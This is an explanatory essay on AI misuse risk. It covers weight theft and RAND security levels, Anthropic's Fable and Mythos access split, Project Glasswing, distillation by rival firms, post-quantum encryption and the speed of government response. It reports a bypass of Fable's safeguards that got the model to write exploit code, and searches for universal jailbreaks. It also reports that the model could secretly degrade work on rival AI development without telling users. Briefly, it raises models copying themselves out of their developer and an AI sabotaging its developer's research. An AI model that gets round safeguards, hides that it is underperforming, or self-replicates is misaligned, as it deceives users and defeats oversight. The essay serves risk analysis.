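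Stolen weights are also cheap to use. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens, so $100 buys more than 20 million tokens. A thief would also need to know the model's architecture, but many employees know it, and the thief might be able to infer it from the weights.

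### Safeguards and theft in one calculation

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year try to use a model for a serious attack, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success if nothing gets in the way. With open weights, that gives 0.1 successful attacks a year, or one a decade. Safeguards that stop 99% of attempts reduce this to 0.001. If there is also a 5% chance each year that someone steals the weights and passes them on, the figure rises to about 0.006, and theft accounts for more than four-fifths of it. For N attempts, a chance p of success, a share s that the safeguards stop and a yearly chance q of theft,

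expected attacks = N × p × [q + (1 − q)(1 − s)].

The last column of the table assumes that risk doubles with each step of capability, as in the example about severity thresholds.

| Setting | Successful attacks per year | Misuse edge, compared with open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 0.1 | Same |
| Safeguards stop 99%, no theft | 0.001 | 6.6 steps higher |
| Safeguards stop 99%, 5% chance of theft | 0.006 | 4.1 steps higher |
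| Safeguards stop 99.9%, 5% chance of theft | 0.005 | 4.3 steps higher |
| Safeguards stop 99%, 1% chance of theft | 0.002 | 5.7 steps higher |

A developer in the third row gains almost nothing from better safeguards and a lot from better security. Theft is the larger problem whenever the chance of it in a given year is above about 1%, the share of attempts that the safeguards miss.

The calculation covers only the first year, but the risk accumulates because a theft can't be undone. If the chance of theft is 5% a year, the chance of a theft within five years is about 23%, and the expected number of attacks in the fifth year is 0.023. The calculation also assumes that the thief shares the model with all 1,000 attackers. A spy agency would probably keep the model to itself, so the other attackers would gain nothing, but the agency's own chance of success could be far higher than 1 in 10,000.

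### Five levels of attacker

RAND found 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff, and judged that strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for weak protection against another. It defined five security levels according to which attackers each level should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Example of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
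| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication and basic access controls |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights stored only on servers, never on staff devices |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist groups and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
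| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights cut off from all outside networks, except those in use by customers |

RAND's definition of SL5 is weaker than the others. It requires only that people could "plausibly" claim the system would stop such operations.

The hardware limit at SL4 relies on weights being much larger than the answers a model writes. Copying out a 2.5-terabyte model through a connection limited to one megabyte a second would take 29 days, while a page of text would take a fraction of a second. Some of the roughly 30 experts RAND interviewed thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would not work and would badly disrupt legitimate use. The experts mostly agreed about the two lowest security levels and disagreed most about the highest. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could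 seriously hinder the most capable states.

### Which capability needs which level

RAND's scale doesn't specify how well a developer should protect a particular model, but Google and Anthropic have each matched security levels to capabilities. Google also uses its own level, SL2+, which is RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted protections it calls ASL-3, which include classifiers and controls against theft.

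| Capability | Google's recommendation | Anthropic's recommendation for the whole industry | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | SL2+ | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Keep or improve ASL-3 |
| Help with novel chemical or biological weapons | No separate threshold | Roughly SL4 | At least ASL-3, covering more uses |
| Help with severe cyberattacks | SL2+ | No threshold | No threshold |
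| Large-scale manipulation | SL2+ | No threshold | No threshold |
| Much faster AI research | SL3 | Roughly SL4 | Ambitious research into better security |
| Full automation of AI research | SL4 | Roughly SL4 | Ambitious research into better security |

Google chose SL2+ for weapons by considering who would benefit. A leak could do great damage because some of these weapons are hard to defend against, but the people who would gain most from the model's help have few resources and probably couldn't steal it. This reasoning works only if the thief and the user are the same person. Meta's language model leaked in 2023 and ended up online, where people with no hacking skill could download it. A criminal group able to steal a model could also sell copies.

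Google accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that can help with cyberattacks, but expects automated defence to limit the damage. It therefore thinks stronger security would probably not justify the slower innovation. Manipulation causes harm more slowly, which leaves society time to respond. Google asks for more security for models that can do AI research, because a thief with enough computing power could use one to reach all the other dangerous capabilities. For a model that only speeds up research, it asks for no more than SL3, because it expects the speedup to come from whole systems and ways of working that a thief would not get with the weights.

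Anthropic recommends SL4 for novel weapons because the attackers would be well-funded teams that might be able to steal the model themselves. But it doesn't promise to reach that level, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations alone. Both companies argue that strong security helps society much less if their competitors don't adopt it. A capable state could exploit the gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it plans to do.

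### How secure are developers now?

In 2024, RAND called SL5 "currently not possible" and thought that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. By 2026, a first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* had set out requirements for data centres, but much work remained before a working data centre could meet them.

Developers don't publish their ratings on RAND's scale. In *Security*, a talk on research organisation FAR.AI's website, the speaker reports that researchers at AI companies sometimes still keep model weights on their laptops. A company that allows this falls short of RAND's example system for SL2.

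In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) wrote that a sophisticated and well-resourced state that made a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of obtaining the model's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. The company did not think that such states were prioritising this, or that the risk was higher than for other models on the market. If "significant" meant 20% a year in the invented example, safeguards that stop 99% of attempts would cut the expected number of attacks by a factor of only about five.

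Google also applies RAND's security levels to models that might copy themselves out of a developer's systems, though it notes that RAND did not design the levels for this. An AI that works inside a company has much the same access as an employee, and SL2 does not cover insider threats. A developer with SL2 security could therefore be fairly safe from ordinary hackers but still exposed to its own model.

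### One model under two names

Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the clearest real example of how access rules move the edge. The two have shared the same weights in every version from 5 (released June 9, 2026) to 5.2 (released November 9). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, while only approved users can use Mythos, which has some of those safeguards removed.

When someone asked Fable 5 about a restricted subject, a classifier stopped the request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it, and the app told the user about the switch. Developers who connected to the model directly got a refusal with a reason, unless they had set up the switch themselves. At launch, Anthropic reported that this affected fewer than 5% of sessions. The restricted subjects were cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. The system card adds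 a fourth, the development of leading AI models.

In cybersecurity tests, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8. So the public got a model that was more capable for most work but could help a hacker only about as much as the older one.

The first users of Mythos 5 were members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme to let defenders patch important software before attackers exploit it. Their version had no cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic planned another version for selected biologists that removed the biology safeguards but kept the cybersecurity ones. This approach gives each group only the dangerous abilities it needs. An attacker could still steal an approved user's login, but Anthropic can close that account, while it can't cut off access to stolen weights.

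All of this depends on the classifiers. Outside testers searched for a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a whole class of harmful requests. Participants in a bounty programme found none in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them widely.

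### The suspension in June

Anthropic suspended both models soon after launch, according to notices on the launch announcement, which give no reason. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that on June 12 the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. The order also covered the company's foreign employees, according to a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), and the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern.

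The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same code. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

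If Anthropic's account is right, the bypass added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do. Anthropic was judging its own product, though testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong. The dispute arose partly because there was no agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed rating each one by how much capability it adds, how many harmful tasks it unlocks, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. In the invented example, a jailbreak that unlocks one minor task would leave the 99% almost unchanged, while a universal one that spread online could cut it to nearly zero.

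### What the restrictions cost

An average interruption rate of 5% of sessions is a poor measure of the effect on people whose work is restricted. If 3% of users worked in security and the classifiers interrupted all their sessions and nobody else's, the average would be only 3%. The security firm CovertSwarm made the same point in *Claude Fable 5*, writing that for people who do security work, "that 5% is the job."

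Biologists initially faced tighter restrictions because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. This let it release the model weeks or months earlier than if it had waited for more precise classifiers. In August, it cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. The change mostly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Anthropic said that Fable was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development, because virology, toxicology and molecule design remained restricted. Dangerous and useful work can look alike in these fields. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

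The rules have since become more precise. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the next version could search for software flaws but not write exploits for them, and that users of the company's programming tool could expect the cybersecurity safeguards to interrupt them about 60% less often. Testing a network by attacking it with the owner's permission remained restricted. Security workers and life scientists could apply for Mythos, although at first only certain US organisations had access. Anthropic had expanded both application programmes by the time it published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

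People want a useful but safe AI to do jobs such as finding security holes and speeding up medical research. A developer that blocks a whole subject may keep a model safe for the public but make it useless for that work. Approved access avoids much of this loss, but only for people the company can check.

### When anyone can download the weights

A developer that releases open weights can no longer control who uses the model or under what conditions. Careful laboratories and criminals can both run it, with or without monitoring, and the developer can't force anyone to install a safer version. The relevant edge is therefore the one for the most dangerous user with enough computing power to run the model.

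Before an open release, a developer can modify the model as an attacker would and test the result. Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues did this before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, training a version to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). That version did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the company's "High" level in both fields. Such a test is much better evidence about the safety of an open release than checking whether the original model refuses harmful requests. But it depends on the testers being as skilled as later attackers, who have years to try and can use newer methods.

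Developers can also remove dangerous material before training, so an attacker has less to unlock. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered out text related to biological threats and trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on the remaining data. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected after training, and the filtering did not visibly harm their other abilities.

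But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool, so an attacker with the right papers could recover part of what the filter had removed. The models were also small, and a more capable one might work out the missing facts from the general biology it had learned. Filtering seems less promising for cyberattacks, because an AI that can find and fix flaws in software has learned most of what it needs to exploit them.

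In the invented example, filtering would have to make each attacker about 17 times less likely to succeed for an open model to be as safe as a guarded one with a 5% chance of theft. Nobody has shown an effect that large on real attackers. Filtering could still raise the edge for open models by a few steps, and unlike any classifier, it keeps working after a theft.

### Copying a model's abilities without its weights

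Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Companies often do this with their own models to make a small one behave like a large one. Someone can also distill a competitor's model by sending it a great many questions, without the weights ever leaving the competitor's servers.

In September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies' joint advisory says they had extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. According to the advisory, they bought subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers, sent requests through resellers that hid who was asking, and switched automatically to another route when an AI provider blocked one.

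RAND's example system for SL3 limits how many answers one set of login details can obtain, but a company can stay below that limit by spreading its requests across thousands of accounts. Anthropic uses a classifier to detect distillation. Since Fable 5.1, it has also prevented new accounts with direct connections from using a known trick to extract the model's reasoning.

The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy, but in Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The advisory's figures measure how much text the companies took, not how much dangerous ability they gained. Opus answers the questions about viruses that are sent to Fable, so a model trained on those answers can't learn Fable's virology. It can still learn planning and programming from Fable, and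 its new owner may add no safeguards. Alibaba and Z.ai also publish models that anyone can download, and researchers used some of them in the self-replication experiments of 2026. Abilities distilled from a well-guarded company's models may therefore end up in open weights.

Research ideas can leak as well. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a person can pass on some of them in a short conversation or learn them by glancing at a screen. Unlike someone who steals model weights, a thief who takes only the ideas still has to pay to train a model.

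### Who decides who gets access?

Whenever access to a powerful model is restricted, someone has to decide who still gets it. The research firm Forrester, in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, argued that the gap between "haves and have-nots in cybersecurity" had widened because Mythos requires both approval and a large budget. A hospital that can't get Mythos may have to defend itself against attackers who have stolen or copied something similar. Governments can also cut off access. The June order disconnected every customer in the world with a single letter, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called it an escalation in the use of export controls.

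A company can also use safety rules against its competitors. Willison reported from Fable 5's first system card that Anthropic could make the model less effective at work to develop leading AI models without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and said it did not want to speed up developers with weaker safeguards. Those developers are also its commercial rivals. Within two days of the launch, Anthropic had replaced the hidden limits with a visible switch to an Opus model, but it still decides what counts as competing work.

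Open weights would prevent this kind of control, so nobody could have switched off an open Fable in June. They would also permanently give every attacker the same abilities. The case for restricting access is therefore stronger when the restriction is temporary and covers a narrow ability. Encouragingly, Anthropic opened the search for software flaws to all Fable users within months of reserving it for approved ones. Restrictions on biology may last much longer, because patching software is far quicker than developing and distributing a vaccine.

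Strong security can itself concentrate power. Few companies could afford SL5, and those that reached it would probably depend on a national security agency. SL5 would also do little to stop a chief executive who wanted to misuse the model. For AI that automates research, Anthropic recommends internal controls on everyone up to the chief executive. It also plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders. Those logs would protect the public from the company's leaders only if someone the leaders didn't control could read them and act.

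## How do defences outside the AI company move the edge?

Security and access rules limit who can use a dangerous ability. They stop working if the weights leak or a less careful company releases a similar model. People outside the company can also reduce the danger by making attacks harder. An AI that can exploit a flaw in a web browser can't do so once the browser's maker has fixed the flaw. An AI's instructions for building a virus are less useful to a criminal if no supplier will sell them the DNA. Such measures change the setting E, so they can raise the upper edge without changes to the model.

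How far the edge rises depends on whether attackers can switch targets. Suppose an AI can break into 1,000 hospitals, and 900 of them then fix the flaws. Someone with a grudge against one hospital is now a tenth as likely to find it vulnerable. If risk doubles with each step of capability, that raises the edge by log₂(10), or about 3.3 steps. But someone who would take a ransom from any hospital can pick one of the other 100, so the edge for that attack hardly moves until nearly every hospital has fixed its flaws.

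### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this approach adaptation and defines it as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability that has already spread to a given extent. Most plans for managing AI risk try to control which systems developers build and how those systems spread. Bernardi and colleagues think such plans block good uses along with bad ones and become less feasible as more developers can build advanced AI.

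The framework divides adaptive measures by when they act. Avoidance makes harmful use of an AI less likely, defence stops harmful use from causing damage, and remedy limits the damage once it has begun. The table gives an example of each for three dangers.

| Danger | Avoid | Defend | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on a power grid | Police arrest ransomware gangs | Operators patch the grid's software | Crews restart the grid by hand |
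| Engineered disease | Courts punish people who plan attacks | Suppliers screen orders for DNA | Doctors give vaccines and treatments |
| Election manipulation | Parties agree not to use fake videos | Platforms remove fake accounts | Officials rerun a tainted vote |

The effects of different defences multiply, because expected damage is the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the average damage of a success. If three mediocre measures each halve a different one of these, expected damage falls to an eighth. If risk doubles with each step in capability, the edge then rises by three steps.

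Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which people assess a risk, work out a response and put it into practice. A society is more resilient if it is better at completing the cycle. It also has to complete the cycle before AI changes again, or each response will protect people only from older models.

Past cycles of adaptation have been slow. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* uses motor vehicles as an example of successful adaptation. Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, but no US state required drivers to wear a seat belt until New York did in 1984. The paper identifies the pace and ubiquity of AI's spread as the new difficulty.

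### The time before an ability spreads

Defenders can prepare before dangerous AI becomes widely available to criminals. The first model with a new ability is usually expensive and belongs to one company, and the ability becomes cheaper and more common later. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer". She thinks using it to prepare is "more realistic and less authoritarian" than trying to keep the ability from spreading. As the cost of building such a model falls, stopping the spread would mean controlling more and more people and computers.

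Let B be the length of the buffer, T_A the time attackers need once they have the ability, and T_D the time defenders need, counted from when the ability first appears. Attackers then have an opening of

T_D − (B + T_A),

or none if the result is negative. Suppose the buffer lasts seven months and attackers need only a few days. A software company that can write a patch and get it to its users in three months finishes with time to spare. A device that never receives updates, and that its owner replaces after five years, is open to attack for nearly four and a half years.

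A buffer of seven months is realistic for at least one ability, exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI estimated that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at this, so other leading developers would have caught up around November 2026 if they had kept to the trend. That estimate is very uncertain, and a theft of the model's weights could end a buffer immediately.

A buffer doesn't protect against whoever has the ability first, which may be the developer's own staff or, if the danger is takeover, the AI itself. Defences that people finish before such an AI exists still help, and Carlsmith's definition of the sweet spot includes patched software among its countermeasures. Patching also makes each attempt by an AI to copy itself onto another machine less likely to succeed.

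Google recommends only SL2+ security for models that can help with severe cyberattacks, because it expects automated defence and social adaptation to limit the damage from a leak. It can't give the same reason for weapons, because defences against some of them are hard to build. It recommends SL4 for AI that can fully automate AI research, partly because a theft could be catastrophic if nobody can defend against the thief's rapidly improving systems.

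The argument about cyberattacks relies on the *potential* for defence. A developer that accepts it saves money on security now and counts on other people to build the defences later.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic deliberately created a buffer in April 2026, when it withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to organisations that could use it to secure their own software. By then the model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The first partners in the programme, Project Glasswing, included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

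Finding flaws turned out to be easier than the work that follows. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. The table shows what happened to the serious flaws in those projects.

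| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated the flaw high or critical | 6,202 |
| Security firms or Anthropic then checked it | 1,752 |
| The flaw was real | 1,587 |
| The flaw was real and as serious as the model had thought | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported a serious flaw to the maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers had patched it | 75 |

The 530 flaws include some that Anthropic sent to maintainers unchecked, at their request. Only 14% of the reported flaws had a patch. Anthropic explained that most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers usually get before a flaw becomes public, that some maintainers patch without announcing it, and that many had more reports than they could handle. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

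Anthropic says that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. If that average covers only finished patches, it is too low because it leaves out the slowest cases. The total number of serious flaws matters more than the average time to patch one. Anthropic estimated that the scan had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, based on the share of checked flaws that were serious. If maintainers fixed 75 a month, they would need more than four years to fix them all.

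The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it strange that almost none of the flaws had a patch and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details. Anthropic withholds them because publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, which is true, but outsiders then can't check the figures. Schneier also denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, the buffer was shorter than it looked, because attackers could already have been searching for the same flaws with publicly available models.

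Companies that fixed their own code did much better than the volunteers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Claude Security, a tool that uses Anthropic's public models, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The comparison suggests that a shortage of people to check and install repairs was holding up the open-source projects. In response, Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it would steadily shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them and getting the patches to users.

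Fixing most flaws may not be enough, because an attacker often needs only one. Suppose a certain AI can find and exploit 20 flaws in a program, and defenders have the same chance of fixing each one, independently of the others.

| Chance that defenders fix each flaw | Chance that at least one stays open |
|---|---|
| 14% | Almost 100% |
| 95% | 64% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

Most of the benefit comes at the very end, so a programme like Glasswing may do little to raise the edge in its first weeks, even if it later raises it a lot. A patch also protects only the devices that receive it. One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, a security library on billions of devices, and would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake of a bank's website. The maintainers have fixed it, but attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, which remains in any device that hasn't been updated.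 Anthropic therefore also recommends measures that don't depend on any particular patch, such as multifactor authentication and detailed logs.

### Moving to new encryption

In late 2026, AI began to threaten a cryptographic defence that takes far longer to replace than a piece of software. Much of today's encryption relies on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Nobody has built such a computer, but organisations have started moving to post-quantum cryptography, which should resist one. Two of the new US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on certain lattice problems being hard to solve. Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

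On November 30, Anthropic published a new attack on problems of this kind, which one of its unreleased models had found. It had shown the results to outside cryptographers two weeks earlier. Their assessment, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), explains that the attack needs a quantum computer and that the number of steps grows unusually slowly as the lattices get larger. For lattices of size n, it is roughly n to the power of a multiple of log n. If that multiple were one, doubling n from 256 to 512 would raise the number of steps from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, whereas an attack that took 2ⁿ steps would go from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹².

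The real attack takes much more computation than this simplified version. CIRG estimates that it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations against even the smallest versions of the standards. Older attacks need vastly fewer operations and are already impractical. The cryptographers expect the attack to improve, but it is uncertain whether any improvement will matter in practice. The US standards agency NIST (2026) said on December 3 that it remained confident in its standards.

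In another warning, on December 2, three US agencies said that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The National Security Agency (NSA) still urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption immediately. It did not name the companies or the algorithms (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). It was unclear whether the warning referred to Anthropic's work, though the NSA's guidance left the lattice-based standards unchanged (Matishak and Martin, 2026). British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies also called for a faster move (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).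 Experts told Geller (2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*) that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they too advised businesses to move quickly.

The move to quantum-resistant encryption will take years. An order that President Trump signed in June gives US agencies until 2035 to finish, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. Google recommends finishing by 2029. Some equipment has built-in encryption that can't be replaced, and *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that some of what agencies buy today may be impossible to secure later.

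Even meeting the deadlines would not protect everything, because the NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read once they can. The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple rule for this problem. Let x be how long a message must stay secret, y how long the move to new encryption will take, and z how long it will be before someone can break the old encryption. Secrets are at risk if

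x + y > z.

A diplomatic cable that must stay secret for 20 years might be sent just before its sender switches to new encryption in 2035. It is then safe only if nobody can break the old encryption before 2055. If the sender switched in 2030, the last such cable sent under the old encryption would need to stay secret only until 2050. Unlike a software patch, new encryption doesn't protect copies an adversary already has.

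Discoveries of this kind also get around all of an AI company's own safeguards. A method for breaking encryption is mathematics, so once someone publishes or leaks it, an attacker can use it without access to the AI that found it. The company can only delay publication and warn people, so the rest of the protection has to come from outside.

CIRG recommends two precautions that would work against attacks nobody has found yet. Organisations can combine encryption schemes that rest on different mathematics, so an attacker has to break both. They can also build systems that let engineers swap schemes quickly, which security experts call cryptographic agility. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes agility as the real measure of readiness. Agility shortens T_D for every future break, including any in the new standards.

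### Why software, disease and persuasion differ

Defenders have the greatest advantage over attackers in well-maintained software. They can run the same AI as the attackers, often earlier and with better access to the code. Once they have fixed every flaw that a model can find, attackers using a model no better than that one will find nothing. A company can also send a single patch to a billion users at almost no cost per copy. The advantage disappears for old devices, abandoned programs and hospitals that can't switch off a machine to update it.

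Nobody can develop and deliver a vaccine against a new pathogen in a few weeks. Britain authorised the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, almost 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Governments and vaccine researchers have since set a goal of developing vaccines within 100 days in future pandemics. An unchecked outbreak that began with one person and doubled every four days would reach about 33 million people in that time, before vaccination began. A buffer doesn't help much here, because researchers can't start on the vaccine until they know what the pathogen is.

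It does help with defences that work against many pathogens. Suppose each infected person infects three others on average. If cleaner indoor air prevented 70% of infections, that number would fall to 0.9, and the outbreak would die out even if nobody had identified the virus. But fitting out a country's schools and offices to clean their air takes years, and people have to pay for it before any attack happens.

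Screening orders for DNA is quicker to improve. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign dangerous proteins, and screening software often missed the new versions. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the variants most likely to still work. But the update can't catch orders placed with a supplier that doesn't screen them, and a buyer can look for such a supplier.

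Persuasion exploits a weakness in people's judgement, and nobody can send out a fix for that. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Fact-checkers can correct the false claims, but the corrections only help if they reach the people who heard those claims.

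Two things favour defenders against large-scale manipulation. It is usually slow, as Google notes, so people may notice a campaign and respond before it has done most of its damage. Opposing sides can also use the same AI, and their efforts may partly cancel out, whereas a second pathogen would not counteract the first. This competition helps less with fraud, because no opposing side is trying to persuade the victim to keep her savings. Teaching people to be sceptical can also do harm, because those who learn to distrust everything they read may ignore a real evacuation order.

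### Should the main defences be outside the model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, because a model seldom has enough context to tell a harmful request from a harmless one. The same persuasive email could be used for a marketing campaign or a fraud, but an email provider can see if it went to 50,000 strangers from an account opened yesterday. Filters that use this information also work whichever model wrote the email, even one with every safeguard removed.

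The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) argues for defensive AI that learns what normal activity looks like and contains whatever deviates from it, because export controls can't keep up with a technology so cheap to copy. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* accepts that AI poses misuse risks but stresses the burden of trying to stop AI from spreading. Nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it was enforceable only because nuclear weapons need enriched uranium.

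Glasswing and the move to new encryption both partly support critics' reply that attackers need days and defenders need years. But defenders can start when the ability first appears, or earlier if they can see it coming, so it is unfair to count their time only from the day of the attack. NIST published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024, more than two years before the warnings of December 2026. Since then, the delay has come mostly from finding and replacing old systems, which AI can speed up only a little when the work involves buying new hardware.

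Narayanan and Kapoor's view fits email fraud and well-maintained software best, because the defences already exist and their owners can update them within a typical buffer. It is least convincing for a new disease, where work on the specific defence can't begin until the attack does, and for messages that an adversary has already copied. It is also little help in judging the risk of takeover, since an AI that could take over might be able to disable the defences or persuade people to switch them off.

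Restricting a model and strengthening outside defences are less opposed than the debate suggests, because in the formula for the opening, a month added to the buffer helps as much as a month taken off the defenders' work. The better way to gain that month depends on the danger. For a browser, it may be better to hire more engineers than to keep a useful model from the public. For virology, no amount of money would produce and distribute a vaccine in a few days, so keeping the restrictions for longer is probably better. An AI company can lengthen the buffer by itself, but it can't make a hospital install a patch or a government buy air filters. Before a company releases a model because such defences are possible, it should therefore check how many are in place.

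## Does a state that can respond quickly make the same AI less dangerous?

Patches and air filters help most if people install them before an attack. Governments can also limit the damage after something has gone wrong, and how fast they do it is part of the setting E. Someone has to notice the incident, trace it to a particular model, have the authority to order a stop, carry out the order and repair the damage.

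### What delay costs

Suppose an AI is spreading through hijacked devices and their number doubles every three days, starting from one. The table compares two invented countries.

| Step | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the incident | 3 days | 15 days |
| Tracing it to a model | 3 days | 12 days |
| Getting the authority to order a stop | 1 day | 10 days |
| Carrying out the order | 2 days | 8 days |
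| Total | 9 days | 45 days |
| Hijacked devices by then | 8 | 32,768 |

Country B takes five times as long and ends up with 4,096 times as many hijacked devices. If damage is proportional to the number of devices, and risk doubles with each step of capability, the upper edge for this danger is 12 steps lower in B than in A. Saving three days at any stage of the response halves the damage, so a government can start with whichever stage is cheapest to shorten.

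Delay matters less for other harms. A fraud that steals $1 million a day costs $9 million in A and $45 million in B, which moves the edge by only 2.3 steps. A chemical attack that is over in an hour does about the same harm in both countries, unless one has better hospitals.

A quick response can also make a spreading population of AI copies die out by bringing G, the average number of successors per copy, below 1. Suppose each copy makes 30 attempts a day to spread, and one in 200 succeeds. A copy that survives for ten days leaves 1.5 successors on average, but one that defenders remove after six days leaves 0.9.

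### Noticing an incident

Governments rely heavily on developers to report what has gone wrong. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. New York's law will allow 72 hours from January 2027. The EU's code of practice allows 2 to 15 days depending on severity, then requires updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). The number of hijacked devices in the example would double within New York's deadline and grow 32-fold in 15 days.

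A developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. Anthropic took until August to find a break-in from January, so even a 24-hour reporting deadline would have left officials uninformed for about seven months. Noticing matters most when the danger is takeover, because an AI that sabotages its developer's research may leave no outside victim to complain. If nobody finds the sabotage, it can affect one new model after another.

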